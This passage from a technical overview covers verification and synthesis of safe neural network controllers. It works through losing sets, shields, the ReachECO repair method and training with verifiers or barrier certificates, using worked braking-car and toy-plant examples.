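the state stays safe. The order matters because the controller can take w0 into account when it chooses u1, but not when it chooses u0.

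Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, describe both problems as games between the controller and its environment. Verification is a one-player game, because a given controller has no choices left to make. Synthesis is a two-player game. Both can be solved backwards from the unsafe set. If f(x, u, w) is the next state, each backward step of verification adds every state x for which

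some w takes f(x, π(x), w) into the set found so far.

Each backward step of synthesis adds every state x for which

for every u, some w takes f(x, u, w) into the set found so far.

The small network from the first section shows how different the results can be. Suppose it controls the plant x' = 2x + u without disturbances, where actions are limited to between −1 and 1 and every state beyond ±2 is unsafe. The network outputs u = −0.5x, so the loop multiplies the state by 1.5 at every step. The strongest action against a large positive state is u = −1, which makes the next state 2x − 1.

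| Backward steps | This network fails from states | Every controller fails from states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | beyond ±2 | beyond ±2 |
| 1 | beyond ±1.33 | beyond ±1.5 |
| 2 | beyond ±0.89 | beyond ±1.25 |
| 3 | beyond ±0.59 | beyond ±1.125 |
| unlimited | all except 0 | beyond ±1 |

If the initial set is [−1, 1], a verifier can show that the network is unsafe with the counterexample x = 1, which leads to 1.5 and then 2.25. A safe controller exists for this set, since u = −x keeps the state at its starting value. If the initial set is [−1.2, 1.2], the verifier can give a similar counterexample, x = 1.2, which leads to 1.8 and then 2.7. But no controller is safe for this larger set, because even with u = −1 at every step, the state goes from 1.2 to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6.

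*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) calls synthesis more ambitious and harder than verification, and *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) also says it has higher complexity. How much harder it is depends on the problem. If an engineer divides the state space into 1,000 cells and allows 10 actions in each, there are 10^1000 possible controllers, but the backward calculation doesn't try them one by one. Each step examines at most 10,000 cell-action pairs, compared with 1,000 for a fixed controller.

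Synthesis can even be easier than verification. Yang and Ozay point out that its backward calculation uses only the plant, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how complicated the controller is. They have in mind systems such as autonomous cars, whose motion is fairly simple but whose controllers are hard to analyse. Synthesis takes much more computation when the plant has many state variables, the sensors give incomplete information, or the result has to be a neural network, which means searching over thousands of weights.

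### A car that brakes too late

A car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, by the same formula as in the cruise control envelope, so here it needs 40 metres. (A car that stops exactly at the obstacle counts as safe.) Suppose the car starts 100 metres away and its controller keeps the speed constant until the distance is 30 metres, then brakes fully. Over those 30 metres, the square of the speed falls by 2 · 5 · 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

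A verifier reports that a car hits an obstacle 5.5 seconds after the start. The controller began full braking at 3.5 seconds, and from then on this was the best action available. If it acts every 0.1 seconds, its last 20 actions were all correct. Full braking could have prevented the collision only if it had begun by three seconds, when the car was 40 metres from the obstacle, so the controller's mistake was to wait another half second.

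If the car instead starts 35 metres from the obstacle at the same speed, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second even if it brakes fully from the first moment. No controller can prevent this, so the problem is the initial set. The engineer has to ensure that the car starts at least 40 metres away, limit its speed at 35 metres to 18.7 metres per second, or fit better brakes.

The losing set is the set of states from which no choice of actions can avoid a later violation. For this car, it contains every state in which the distance d to the obstacle is less than v²/10, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 90 metres at 30 metres per second. Kresse and colleagues define the losing set as the complement of the largest controlled invariant set. A set is controlled invariant if, from each of its states, some available action keeps the system safe until the next control step and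 in the set at that step. For the car, full braking is such an action. If the car is 40 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, one second of full braking brings it to 22.5 metres and 15 metres per second. Since 15²/10 = 22.5, the car is still just outside the losing set.

An invariant in the earlier sections is defined for a system with one fixed controller, while a controlled invariant set requires only that each state in the set has some action that keeps the system inside it. Choosing one of these actions in each state therefore gives a safe controller.

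Roboticists use other names for the losing set. *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the system follows. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle uses the title phrase for the set of all such states.

The losing set depends on the actions that the model allows. If the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs only 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a controller that brakes at 30 metres would be safe. If the car can also steer, it may be able to swerve round a small obstacle. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of AI driving models, uses a limit of 8 metres per second squared to identify collisions that braking can't prevent. At its shortest look-ahead time, half a second, 22% of the samples in one data set and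 28% in the other are collisions of this kind. An evaluator can't use these samples to judge whether a model brakes soon enough to avoid a crash.

The losing set also depends on what the controller can observe. Yang and Ozay give an example with six states, where only state 6 is unsafe. With perfect information, a controller can stay safe from states 1 to 4, but it has to choose one action in state 3 and a different one in state 4. Any controller that relies on their noisy sensor can fail from at least one of these two states. One controller can be safe from states 1, 2 and 3, and another from 1, 2 and 4, but none from all four. No single controller is best here, so the designer has to know which starting states matter.

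### What a failed proof leaves open

After a verdict of "unknown", the engineer may not need to change the controller. Kresse and colleagues tested a controller that steers a car between two obstacles, and all 1,000 simulated runs were safe. Their verifier still found a possible violation after three control steps. If the simulations missed a rare failure, the controller has to change, but if the verifier's bounds were too loose, tighter ones could rule out the violation.

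A confirmed counterexample shows that the controller is unsafe, but not whether a safe one exists. To find out, the engineer needs to know whether the initial set overlaps the losing set. This is easy to check for a car on a straight road, but LaValle writes that for more general systems there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is in the region of inevitable collision. In his example, a small airplane has flown into a cave with a complicated network of corridors, and whether it can get out depends on all of them.

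Yang and Ozay distinguish generic failures, which start from states where the environment can defeat any controller, from failures specific to one controller. An ordinary verifier doesn't make this distinction. Failing to find a replacement controller doesn't prove that a failure is generic, because the search may have left out the right action or used bounds that were too loose.

If a safe controller does exist, the engineer has to decide which action to change. One rule is to forbid any action that leads to an unsafe state at the next step. In the braking example, this rule takes effect just before the collision, when every available action leads to a crash. Kresse and colleagues reject the rule for this reason. An engineer who knows about the 40-metre limit still has many options. The car could brake fully at 40 metres, or brake gently from the start at 2 metres per second squared, which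 also stops it in 100 metres. Both controllers avoid the obstacle, and the engineer can't use the collision report to choose between them.

Changing a controller to fix one failure may cause another. Ravanbakhsh discusses an insulin pump that has to keep a patient's glucose level between 70 and 200, and a verifier that finds a run in which the level reaches 230. A larger maximum dose might prevent that peak, but it could also take the level below 70 when the patient skips a meal. After changing the dose, the designer has to verify the controller again from the beginning.

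It is hard to change one of a neural network's actions without affecting others. In the small network, a single weight determines the action at every positive state. Changing it from −0.5 to −1 to make the start x = 1 safe also doubles the action at x = 0.1, where nobody had found a fault. A large network gives training more freedom, but its weights still affect many states. When Kresse and colleagues retrained a cruise controller five times with a reward for keeping its distance, its original performance fell substantially in some runs. Every version they tested during retraining still crashed from some starts near the losing set.

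### What verification can contribute to a design

Verification can still help with design if the verifier is part of the synthesis procedure, as it is in three methods. Zhao and colleagues train a controller and a barrier certificate together and then have an SMT solver check the certificate. They call this "verification-in-the-loop synthesis". Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a simple program that imitates a neural controller, and use counterexamples to improve the program until a proof succeeds. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) contrasts the usual "design-then-verify" with "design-while-verify", in which computed reachable sets guide the training.

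If there are only finitely many possible controllers, a complete verifier is in principle enough to design a safe one. A program can list the controllers and test each until it finds a safe one or has ruled them all out. The difficulty is efficiency, which Zhao and colleagues include in their claim. With the 1,000 cells and 10 actions from above, the program might have to test 10^1000 controllers.

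Training controllers until one passes verification works well if training usually produces safe ones. In the F1/10 study, 10 of the 12 controllers passed without any repair. If each attempt had the same chance of success, an engineer would need 1.2 attempts on average. If only one trained controller in a million were safe, the average would be a million attempts. A verifier's usefulness as a design tool therefore depends on how the candidates are produced.

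Counterexamples can improve the candidates. In the braking example, the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 100/10 = 10 metres, so the controller should have begun to brake at 40 metres instead of 30. When the car starts at 35 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second and would need another 5 metres to stop. It was already braking from the start, so the initial set has to change.

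However, this calculation needs the braking equation and the knowledge that full braking is the best action, as well as the counterexample. An engineer may not know the equivalent equations or best action for a drone with 12 state variables. The calculation also corrects only one run. A car approaching at 25 metres per second has to brake at 62.5 metres, which the counterexample at 20 metres per second doesn't show by itself. If the reported violation comes only from loose bounds, the correction addresses a fault that doesn't exist.

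*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives some evidence that counterexamples are not enough. The method trains controllers that bring a system to a target state. Its first stage estimates the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller succeeds, and its second stage uses counterexamples. Without the first stage, the method produced no verifiable result for a cart-pole or a quadrotor moving in a plane. It also failed when the first stage picked its training states at random. With the intended first stage and no counterexamples, the trained controllers still passed checks on individual trajectories. In these tests, the choice of training states mattered at least as much as the counterexamples, though the evidence covers only one method on two systems and concerns stability rather than collision avoidance.

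A controller that passes verification for the right property and a good enough model does not need to be redesigned. When a controller fails, the verdict does not generally provide a safe replacement or show that one exists. Doing either requires a search over actions or controllers, with the verifier as one part of that search.

### Synthesis needs a model and a specification too

If the only requirement is that a car avoids collisions, a controller that keeps the car parked passes verification, and a synthesis tool may legitimately return it. LaValle describes a similar case in which a car has driven into a dead-end alley and can't reverse. The car can avoid a collision by stopping, so it isn't in the region of inevitable collision, but it will never reach its destination.

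Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their learned controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability. In one example, a car has to follow a straight line, and it counts as safe if it stays within 5 units of the line and its heading stays within 90 degrees of the line's direction. A car that drives steadily 4 units to one side meets this requirement. Anyone who wants it to drive on the line has to include that in the specification or the training objective. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the design of learned components with desired properties as an open challenge, and even this challenge assumes that someone has already worked out how to state the properties formally.

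Synthesis depends on the model as much as verification does. If the model sets a car's braking at 5 metres per second squared, the tool may produce a controller that, at 20 metres per second, starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2, it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second. If the model allows any braking strength from 2 to 5, the controller has to work at the weakest, and the losing set at 20 metres per second grows from distances below 40 metres to distances below 100.

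This caution can rule out useful controllers. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) points out that if the environment in a two-player game can cause disturbances at will, it can use them to violate the specification. If the model allows the brakes to fail completely at any moment and the car can't steer, every state in which the car is moving towards the obstacle is in the losing set. The tool then correctly reports that no safe controller exists for those states, although a controller that brakes in time would almost always avoid the collision.

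## Getting from a failed proof to a safe controller

After a failed proof, an engineer can choose a different controller or add a component that overrides the existing one. Neither option changes the network's weights. The engineer can also change what the controller itself does, either by repairing some of its actions or by training a new network with the verifier's help.

### Selecting from many trained controllers

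Selection means training many networks with different random seeds and training algorithms, then keeping those that pass verification. The verifier only filters the trained networks. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach on the Turtlebot 3, a small robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven LiDAR distances, measured 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The network has two layers of 16 ReLU units and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right.

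The team trained policies (the reinforcement learning term for controllers) with three algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so ordinary tests gave little reason to prefer one over another. Marabou then checked six properties of each policy. Three require that the robot not drive into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn instead. The other three rule out endless turning on the spot, either alternating between left and right or continuing in one direction.

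A collision property involves one call of the network, but a full circle involves 12, one for each 30-degree turn. The formula therefore has to connect 12 sets of sensor readings, although the layout of the room is unknown. Amir and colleagues connected them using the fact that the laser beams are also 30 degrees apart. When the robot turns right, each beam points where its neighbour pointed before, so l1, …, l7 take the previous values of l2, …, l8, and only l8 is a new measurement. After 12 turns, the readings are the same as at the start. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the robot will circle forever.

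Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. At that rate, an engineer who trained 100 policies would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding none that passes. The training algorithm mattered a great deal. Marabou found no collision violation in 24 of the PPO policies, but at least one in every DDQN policy.

Single-step checks usually took seconds, but full-circle checks usually took hours, and about 10% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit. A faster search, which follows the gradient of the network's output towards a violation, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found, so a filter based on it could let unsafe policies through.

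Further training does not reliably fix a policy that fails. Amir and colleagues saved the policy at five stages of each training run and looked for runs in which an earlier version never circled but a later one did. They counted 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO.

The two surviving policies passed six checks, but this doesn't prove that the robot never collides or that it reaches its target. The robot could still drive in a large loop around the room. The policies also differ in quality, because one moves forward only if an obstacle ahead is twice as far away as the other requires. Selecting a policy that passes the checks doesn't change the performance it learned in training, but selection doesn't help when every candidate fails.

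### Shields

A shield leaves an unsafe network in place and, at every control step, overrides it if necessary. Zhu and colleagues find a simple program that imitates the network and has a safety proof, then use that program as the shield's backup.

1. It uses the plant model to calculate the state to which the network's action would lead.
2. If this state lies in the program's invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
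3. Otherwise, the shield substitutes the program's action, which keeps the system in the invariant.

The search is therefore for a program and an invariant, and the network can be as complicated as its designers like. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, Zhu and colleagues found the program

u = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

The invariant is a polynomial barrier certificate. If the method cannot find a proof for a single program that covers the whole initial set, it shrinks the set around one starting state until a proof succeeds. It then picks a starting state that the proof does not cover and repeats the search. The result is a list of programs, each with its own invariant. The method needed three programs for a version of the pendulum that must not swing more than 23 degrees.

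In the last section's plant, x' = 2x + u, actions lie between −1 and 1, and every state beyond ±2 is unsafe. The network u = −0.5x fails from every start except zero. The program u = −x keeps the state unchanged, so [−1, 1] is an invariant for it. From 0.4, the network moves the state to 0.6 and then 0.9, and the shield allows both steps. The next step would lead to 1.35, so the shield replaces the network's action, −0.45, with the program's, −0.9, and the state stays at 0.9. The network outputs −0.45 at every later step and the shield overrides it each time, so the system stays safe indefinitely, but under the program's control rather than the network's.

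Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 plants with 2 to 18 state variables, in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. Seven of the networks never violated their safety property, even without a shield. The other eight did, and the shields prevented every violation.

| Plant | Violations without shield | Overrides with shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon of four cars | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
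| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Most shields rarely intervened in the five million decisions that each network made. In the platoon of eight cars, much as in the small example, the network tended to repeat an unsafe choice right after the shield corrected it, until the shield had brought the cars into a region the network could handle. In the oscillator, about a quarter of the overrides were unnecessary.

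The network is still worth keeping because the simple programs perform worse on their own. The cart-pole took 1,913 steps on average to settle under its program and 681 under the shielded network. A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole by 0.15 metres, they found a new shield in 239 seconds, while training a network of the size used in this test took at least 1,500 seconds.

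A shield with a small invariant blocks actions that would have been safe. A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, but it increases the running time. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the number of overrides by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. With degree 2, the search found no invariant within two hours.

The shield also depends on the plant model at runtime, because it evaluates each action by the state the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues predict this state with Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each 0.01-second step. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear plants. If the real state ends up outside the invariant, the proof no longer applies to the backup program.

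Later work tries to limit when a shield has to act. Kresse and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Corsi and colleagues that verifies the network in advance to find the regions where it needs a shield, so the shield can stay off elsewhere. They also describe a 2025 design by Maderbacher and colleagues that lets a high-performance controller act only within a certified region from which a more basic controller can recover.

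### Repairing only the actions that fail

ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, changes the controller's own actions only where a failed proof gives a reason to. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues test it on differentiable weightless controllers, which consist mainly of small tables of ones and zeros. An engineer can train these with gradients, like a neural network, but the finished controller is a digital circuit. A verifier doesn't need to bound its output, because the action in each cell is a known constant.

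The procedure has five steps.

1. **Forward reachability.** The verifier computes boxes that contain all reachable states, one control step at a time, and splits them at the edges of the policy cells. It stops at any box from which the controller's action might lead to an unsafe state or to a state that it already knows to be losing.
2. **Search for another action.** ReachECO looks for an action that is safe for one step from the failing box.
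3. **Backtracking.** If it finds none, it goes back to the box from which the failing box came and looks for actions that are safe for two steps. It goes on like this, one step further back and one step further ahead each time. An action counts only if a safe continuation exists from every box to which it can lead.
4. **Combining the repairs.** Each search may produce several safe continuations, and different searches may demand different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the demands and stays close to the original controller. If there is a conflict, ReachECO backtracks further.
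5. **Patching and rechecking.** ReachECO changes the selected cells and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The procedure ends when the proof reaches the chosen horizon, or earlier if all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the step before. In the second case the boxes form an invariant, so the proof holds for all later steps.

The car that brakes too late, from the last section, shows why backtracking is necessary. It approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, but its controller brakes only when the distance is 30 metres or less. Suppose the controller acts once a second and can choose only between no braking and full braking. From a start at 100 metres, the run ends like this:

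| Time | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | none |
| 4 s | 20 m | 20 m/s | full braking |
| 5 s | 2.5 m | 15 m/s | full braking, then collision |

At five seconds, neither action prevents the collision. ReachECO goes back to four seconds and searches for two safe seconds, but full braking leads to the same state at five seconds, and no braking is worse. It then goes back to three seconds and searches for three safe seconds. Full braking now takes the car to 22.5, 10 and 2.5 metres from the obstacle, and one more second of braking stops it exactly at the obstacle. The original controller already brakes fully at all these later distances, so the repair changes only one cell, the one for 40 metres and 20 metres per second. ReachECO can also record the states at four and five seconds as losing, so that later searches stop as soon as they reach them.

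Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and that every controller it returns is safe according to the model. If the search tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever some assignment of actions to cells can pass the same checks. They call this exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there may be far too many actions to try. As with any failed search for a replacement, an "unknown" from ReachECO doesn't rule out a safe controller, because the cells may be too coarse.

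The main experiment used five cruise controllers for the simple vehicle model from the differential dynamic logic study. Before repair, 12% to 33% of each controller's simulated runs ended in a collision. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe indefinitely from about 96% of the states in which the gap between the cars is below 100 and shrinking, and a collision is still avoidable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions carry a heavy penalty.

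When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing set, repair and verification took about 2 seconds per controller and changed the action in 8% of states. When they supplied only the unsafe set, it took about 19 seconds and changed the action in 13% of states. But in the slower runs, ReachECO considered only full braking as an alternative, so the engineers had already chosen the corrective action.

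A search with 11 candidate actions was much slower. For gaps of up to 30, it took 163 seconds, or 29 seconds when it recorded losing states. For gaps of up to 100, it would have had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which allows about 285 billion action sequences. Kresse and colleagues describe that search as infeasible.

Retraining the cruise controllers on the failing states, mixed with examples of the old behaviour, also produced verified controllers, but it required the losing set and changed much more than the faulty actions. It changed the circuit controllers' actions in 97% of states and took about 25 seconds, including verification. For the ReLU networks, it changed actions in 48% of states and took about half an hour.

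The five retraining runs from the last section used STLGym, which fine-tunes a controller with a reward derived from a formal safety requirement, and did not use the losing set. None reached 100% safety, even in simulation, after 200,000 additional training steps. These runs started from a ReLU network instead of the circuit controllers, so the comparison with ReachECO is not exact.

A ReLU network can also be repaired locally. A method called REASSURE adds small patch networks around the faulty regions, and here it changed the action in only 1.2% of states. The repair removed the known faults, but the verifier that had found them doesn't support the patched network's structure, so the repaired controller was left without a proof.

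The Car2D experiment uses the car from the last section, which drives between obstacles and had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification at the third step. ReachECO ran 1,453 searches, only seven of which had to extend three steps ahead. In 42 seconds it changed the steering in 39 cells, and the new controller passed verification. The simulated runs almost never visit some of these cells, so the repair may have changed harmless actions there just to pass verification.

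ReachECO also produced proofs for three spacecraft docking controllers, in 15 minutes to a little over an hour each. Each proof covers the more than 850 control steps it takes the spacecraft to dock. One controller needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of its simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

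No tool in the yearly competition has verified the docking benchmark, but that benchmark uses a tanh network, whose output a tool has to bound over whole sets of states. The controllers here are quantised circuits with one action per cell, so the two results are not comparable. One of these controllers passed without any repair, which suggests that the type of controller accounts for much of the success.

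A repaired controller resembles a shield computed in advance. It needs no plant model on board and no separate backup program, and it behaves exactly as before outside the patched cells. The main obstacle is scaling to larger plants, because both the number of cells and the depth of the search can grow quickly. The plants in these experiments have only two or four state variables.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

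An engineer can include the verifier's bounds in the training objective instead of correcting a finished network. Training can then adjust all the network's weights to improve those bounds. This is possible because methods such as CROWN calculate bounds with differentiable formulas, so gradients can be used to determine how a small change in each weight would move a bound.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, add a penalty whenever a computed set overlaps the unsafe set. If the unsafe states are those from a to b, and the bounds on the state are l and r, a suitable penalty is

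max(r − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

Suppose the states from 2 to 3 are unsafe and the bounds are 1 and 2.2. The penalty is 0.2 · 2 = 0.4, and it falls to zero once training lowers the upper bound to 2. The objective still includes the ordinary reward, so training also favors a network that performs its task well.

A penalty on all 50 steps from the beginning would be hard to reduce, since the bounds for late steps are very loose at first. Wu and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, training until the bounds are safe for one step, then for two, and so on. If a stage does not succeed after a fixed number of attempts, they move on to the next. Starting regions that came close to a violation stay in the training data, so that progress on step 20 doesn't undo the result for step 5. To save memory, the later stages take the bounds at an intermediate step as a new starting set and calculate gradients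 only from there.

Some starting states usually still fail. Wu and colleagues keep the network for the starting states where the proof succeeds, group the others by the kind of violation, and fine-tune a separate copy for each group. At run time, the starting state determines which network controls the system. The two-dimensional quadrotor task with fixed obstacles needed four networks, and lane following needed one.

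They compared the results with five methods for safe reinforcement learning. "Steps proved" in the table is the longest horizon for which every state in the initial set has a proof.

| System | Steps proved | Best other method | Reward | Highest reward among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
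| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The difference in horizons exaggerates the difference between the controllers, because one small unproved region is enough to shorten the horizon. In lane following, the controller with the highest reward had an 80-step proof from 99.8% of the initial set, but the longest proof for the entire set covered only seven steps. The new method produced a controller with an 80-step proof for the entire set, but its reward was 44% lower. In the other four systems, the reward fell slightly or not at all.

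The evidence beyond the proved horizon comes from simulation. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states per system and saw no violations over 500 steps. They acknowledge that an invariant would give a stronger guarantee, but say that invariants have been extremely hard to prove for all but the simplest dynamics. Their proofs also treat the plant as a ReLU network that approximates the real equations, so the proofs apply to the original model only with a bound on the approximation error.

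In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train using only the computed bounds, with no external reward. Their objective measures how far the centres of the computed sets are from the goal, how much the sets overlap the obstacles, how large they are, and how much they change from one step to the next near the end of the run.

The size of the sets matters because two networks can behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to verify. In the first section's loop, x' = x + u, the controller

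u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

gives u = −0.5x, and both its units have a kink at zero. For starts in [−1, 1], quick linear bounds with a flat lower line put the next state anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller

u = 1 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 2)

takes exactly the same actions on [−1, 1], but its only unit is always active there. The same quick bounds now give the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5]. A penalty on the size of the computed sets favours this second network, although no simulation could tell the two apart.

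Chaudhury and colleagues observed this effect with a simple car model. They trained one controller with a large penalty on size and another with a small one. The two drove almost identically, but the computed sets were much tighter for the first. In another test, the penalty on change near the end led to an invariant, because the set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22. The invariant is about 5.5 units long and one unit wide, while the goal is a one-unit square. The proof therefore shows that the car stays near the goal, but not necessarily in it.

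The approach also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables, which reached its goal in 20 steps while the computed sets avoided two obstacles. On the car model, Chaudhury and colleagues report better results than with the numerical gradients of *Verification in the Loop*, the "design-while-verify" method from the last section. But a penalty only discourages violations, so training can end with sets that still overlap an obstacle. The controller therefore needs a final check.

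Kresse and colleagues use the term **set-based training** for methods that include information about computed sets in the training objective, so that a later proof is more likely to succeed. Such training can also make the proof much faster. For example, in the 2026 competition report by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA took 2.3 seconds for the robust navigation controller and 412 seconds for the standard one, about 180 times as long. A single pair of networks can't establish how large the speedup usually is. A fast proof is also useful later, because every change to the initial set or the specification requires a new one.

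### Learning the controller and its certificate together

The methods above are meant to produce bounds that stay clear of the unsafe set, usually over a limited horizon. To get a proof for unlimited time, an engineer can instead train a controller and a barrier certificate together. The certificate search in the section on unlimited time kept the controller fixed, so it could succeed only if the controller was already safe. Joint training can use a counterexample to adjust either the certificate or the controller.

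This example uses the plant x' = 2x + u again, but now without a limit on the action. The initial set is [−1, 1], and states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The learner starts with the controller u = −0.5x and the candidate certificate B(x) = |x| − 1.5, which is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. The remaining condition, with λ = 0.5, requires B at the next state to be at most half of B at the current state.

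At x = 1, B is −0.5, so its next value may be at most −0.25. But the controller moves the state to 1.5, where B is 0. No other certificate would help, because this controller really does leave the safe region. If the learner changes the controller to u = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x, and the condition becomes

0.5|x| − 1.5 ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.75,

which is true for every x. The same certificate now proves that the new controller is safe for unlimited time.

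Zhao and colleagues train controllers this way in the barrier certificate work described in the last section. As when searching for a certificate alone, a solver has to confirm that the conditions hold beyond the sample states, and a failed search proves nothing.

Chaudhury and colleagues object that it is not obvious which counterexamples to add at each round of training, or how many. Zhao and colleagues found that performance can also suffer if the training objective covers little besides safety.

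Joint training can also start from an existing controller. According to Kresse and colleagues, a 2024 method by Mandal and colleagues fine-tunes a controller together with a certificate that combines a Lyapunov function and a barrier. The repair then has to consider only one step at a time, which avoids the deep searches of ReachECO. However, a solver has to check the certificate, and that check takes the most computation.

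### Choosing a method

All these methods need a correct specification, and a closed-loop guarantee also needs an accurate plant model. The experiments used different plants and controllers, so their running times can't be used to rank the methods. An engineer can choose better based on the plant and controller at hand. A shield suits a plant for which a simple backup controller is easy to prove safe, even if the network is too large to verify. Repair suits a low-dimensional plant and a controller whose actions are mostly right. Retraining makes more sense when the proof fails in many places or takes too long.

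| Method | What must be known | Guarantee | Effect on performance | Final verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | a training method that sometimes produces a controller that passes | the checked properties only | none on the chosen network | already done by the filter |
| Shield | a plant model at run time and a backup program with an invariant | unlimited time, from starts in the invariant | overrides can slow the system or take over completely | needed for the program and invariant, not for the network |
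| ReachECO | a plant model, a controller with policy cells and useful alternative actions; the losing set saves time | the chosen horizon, or unlimited time if the sets stop spreading | changes only in the patched cells | part of the procedure |
| Curriculum training | a plant model with computable gradients, here a ReLU network | a limited number of steps | small in four tests, a 44% loss of reward in the fifth | needed for the full horizon; it also assigns starts to networks |
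| Penalties on computed sets | a plant model with computable gradients | none from training alone | can be very small | needed |
| Joint training with a certificate | a plant model and a suitable form of certificate | unlimited time once a solver confirms the certificate | can be poor if safety is the only objective | needed for the certificate |
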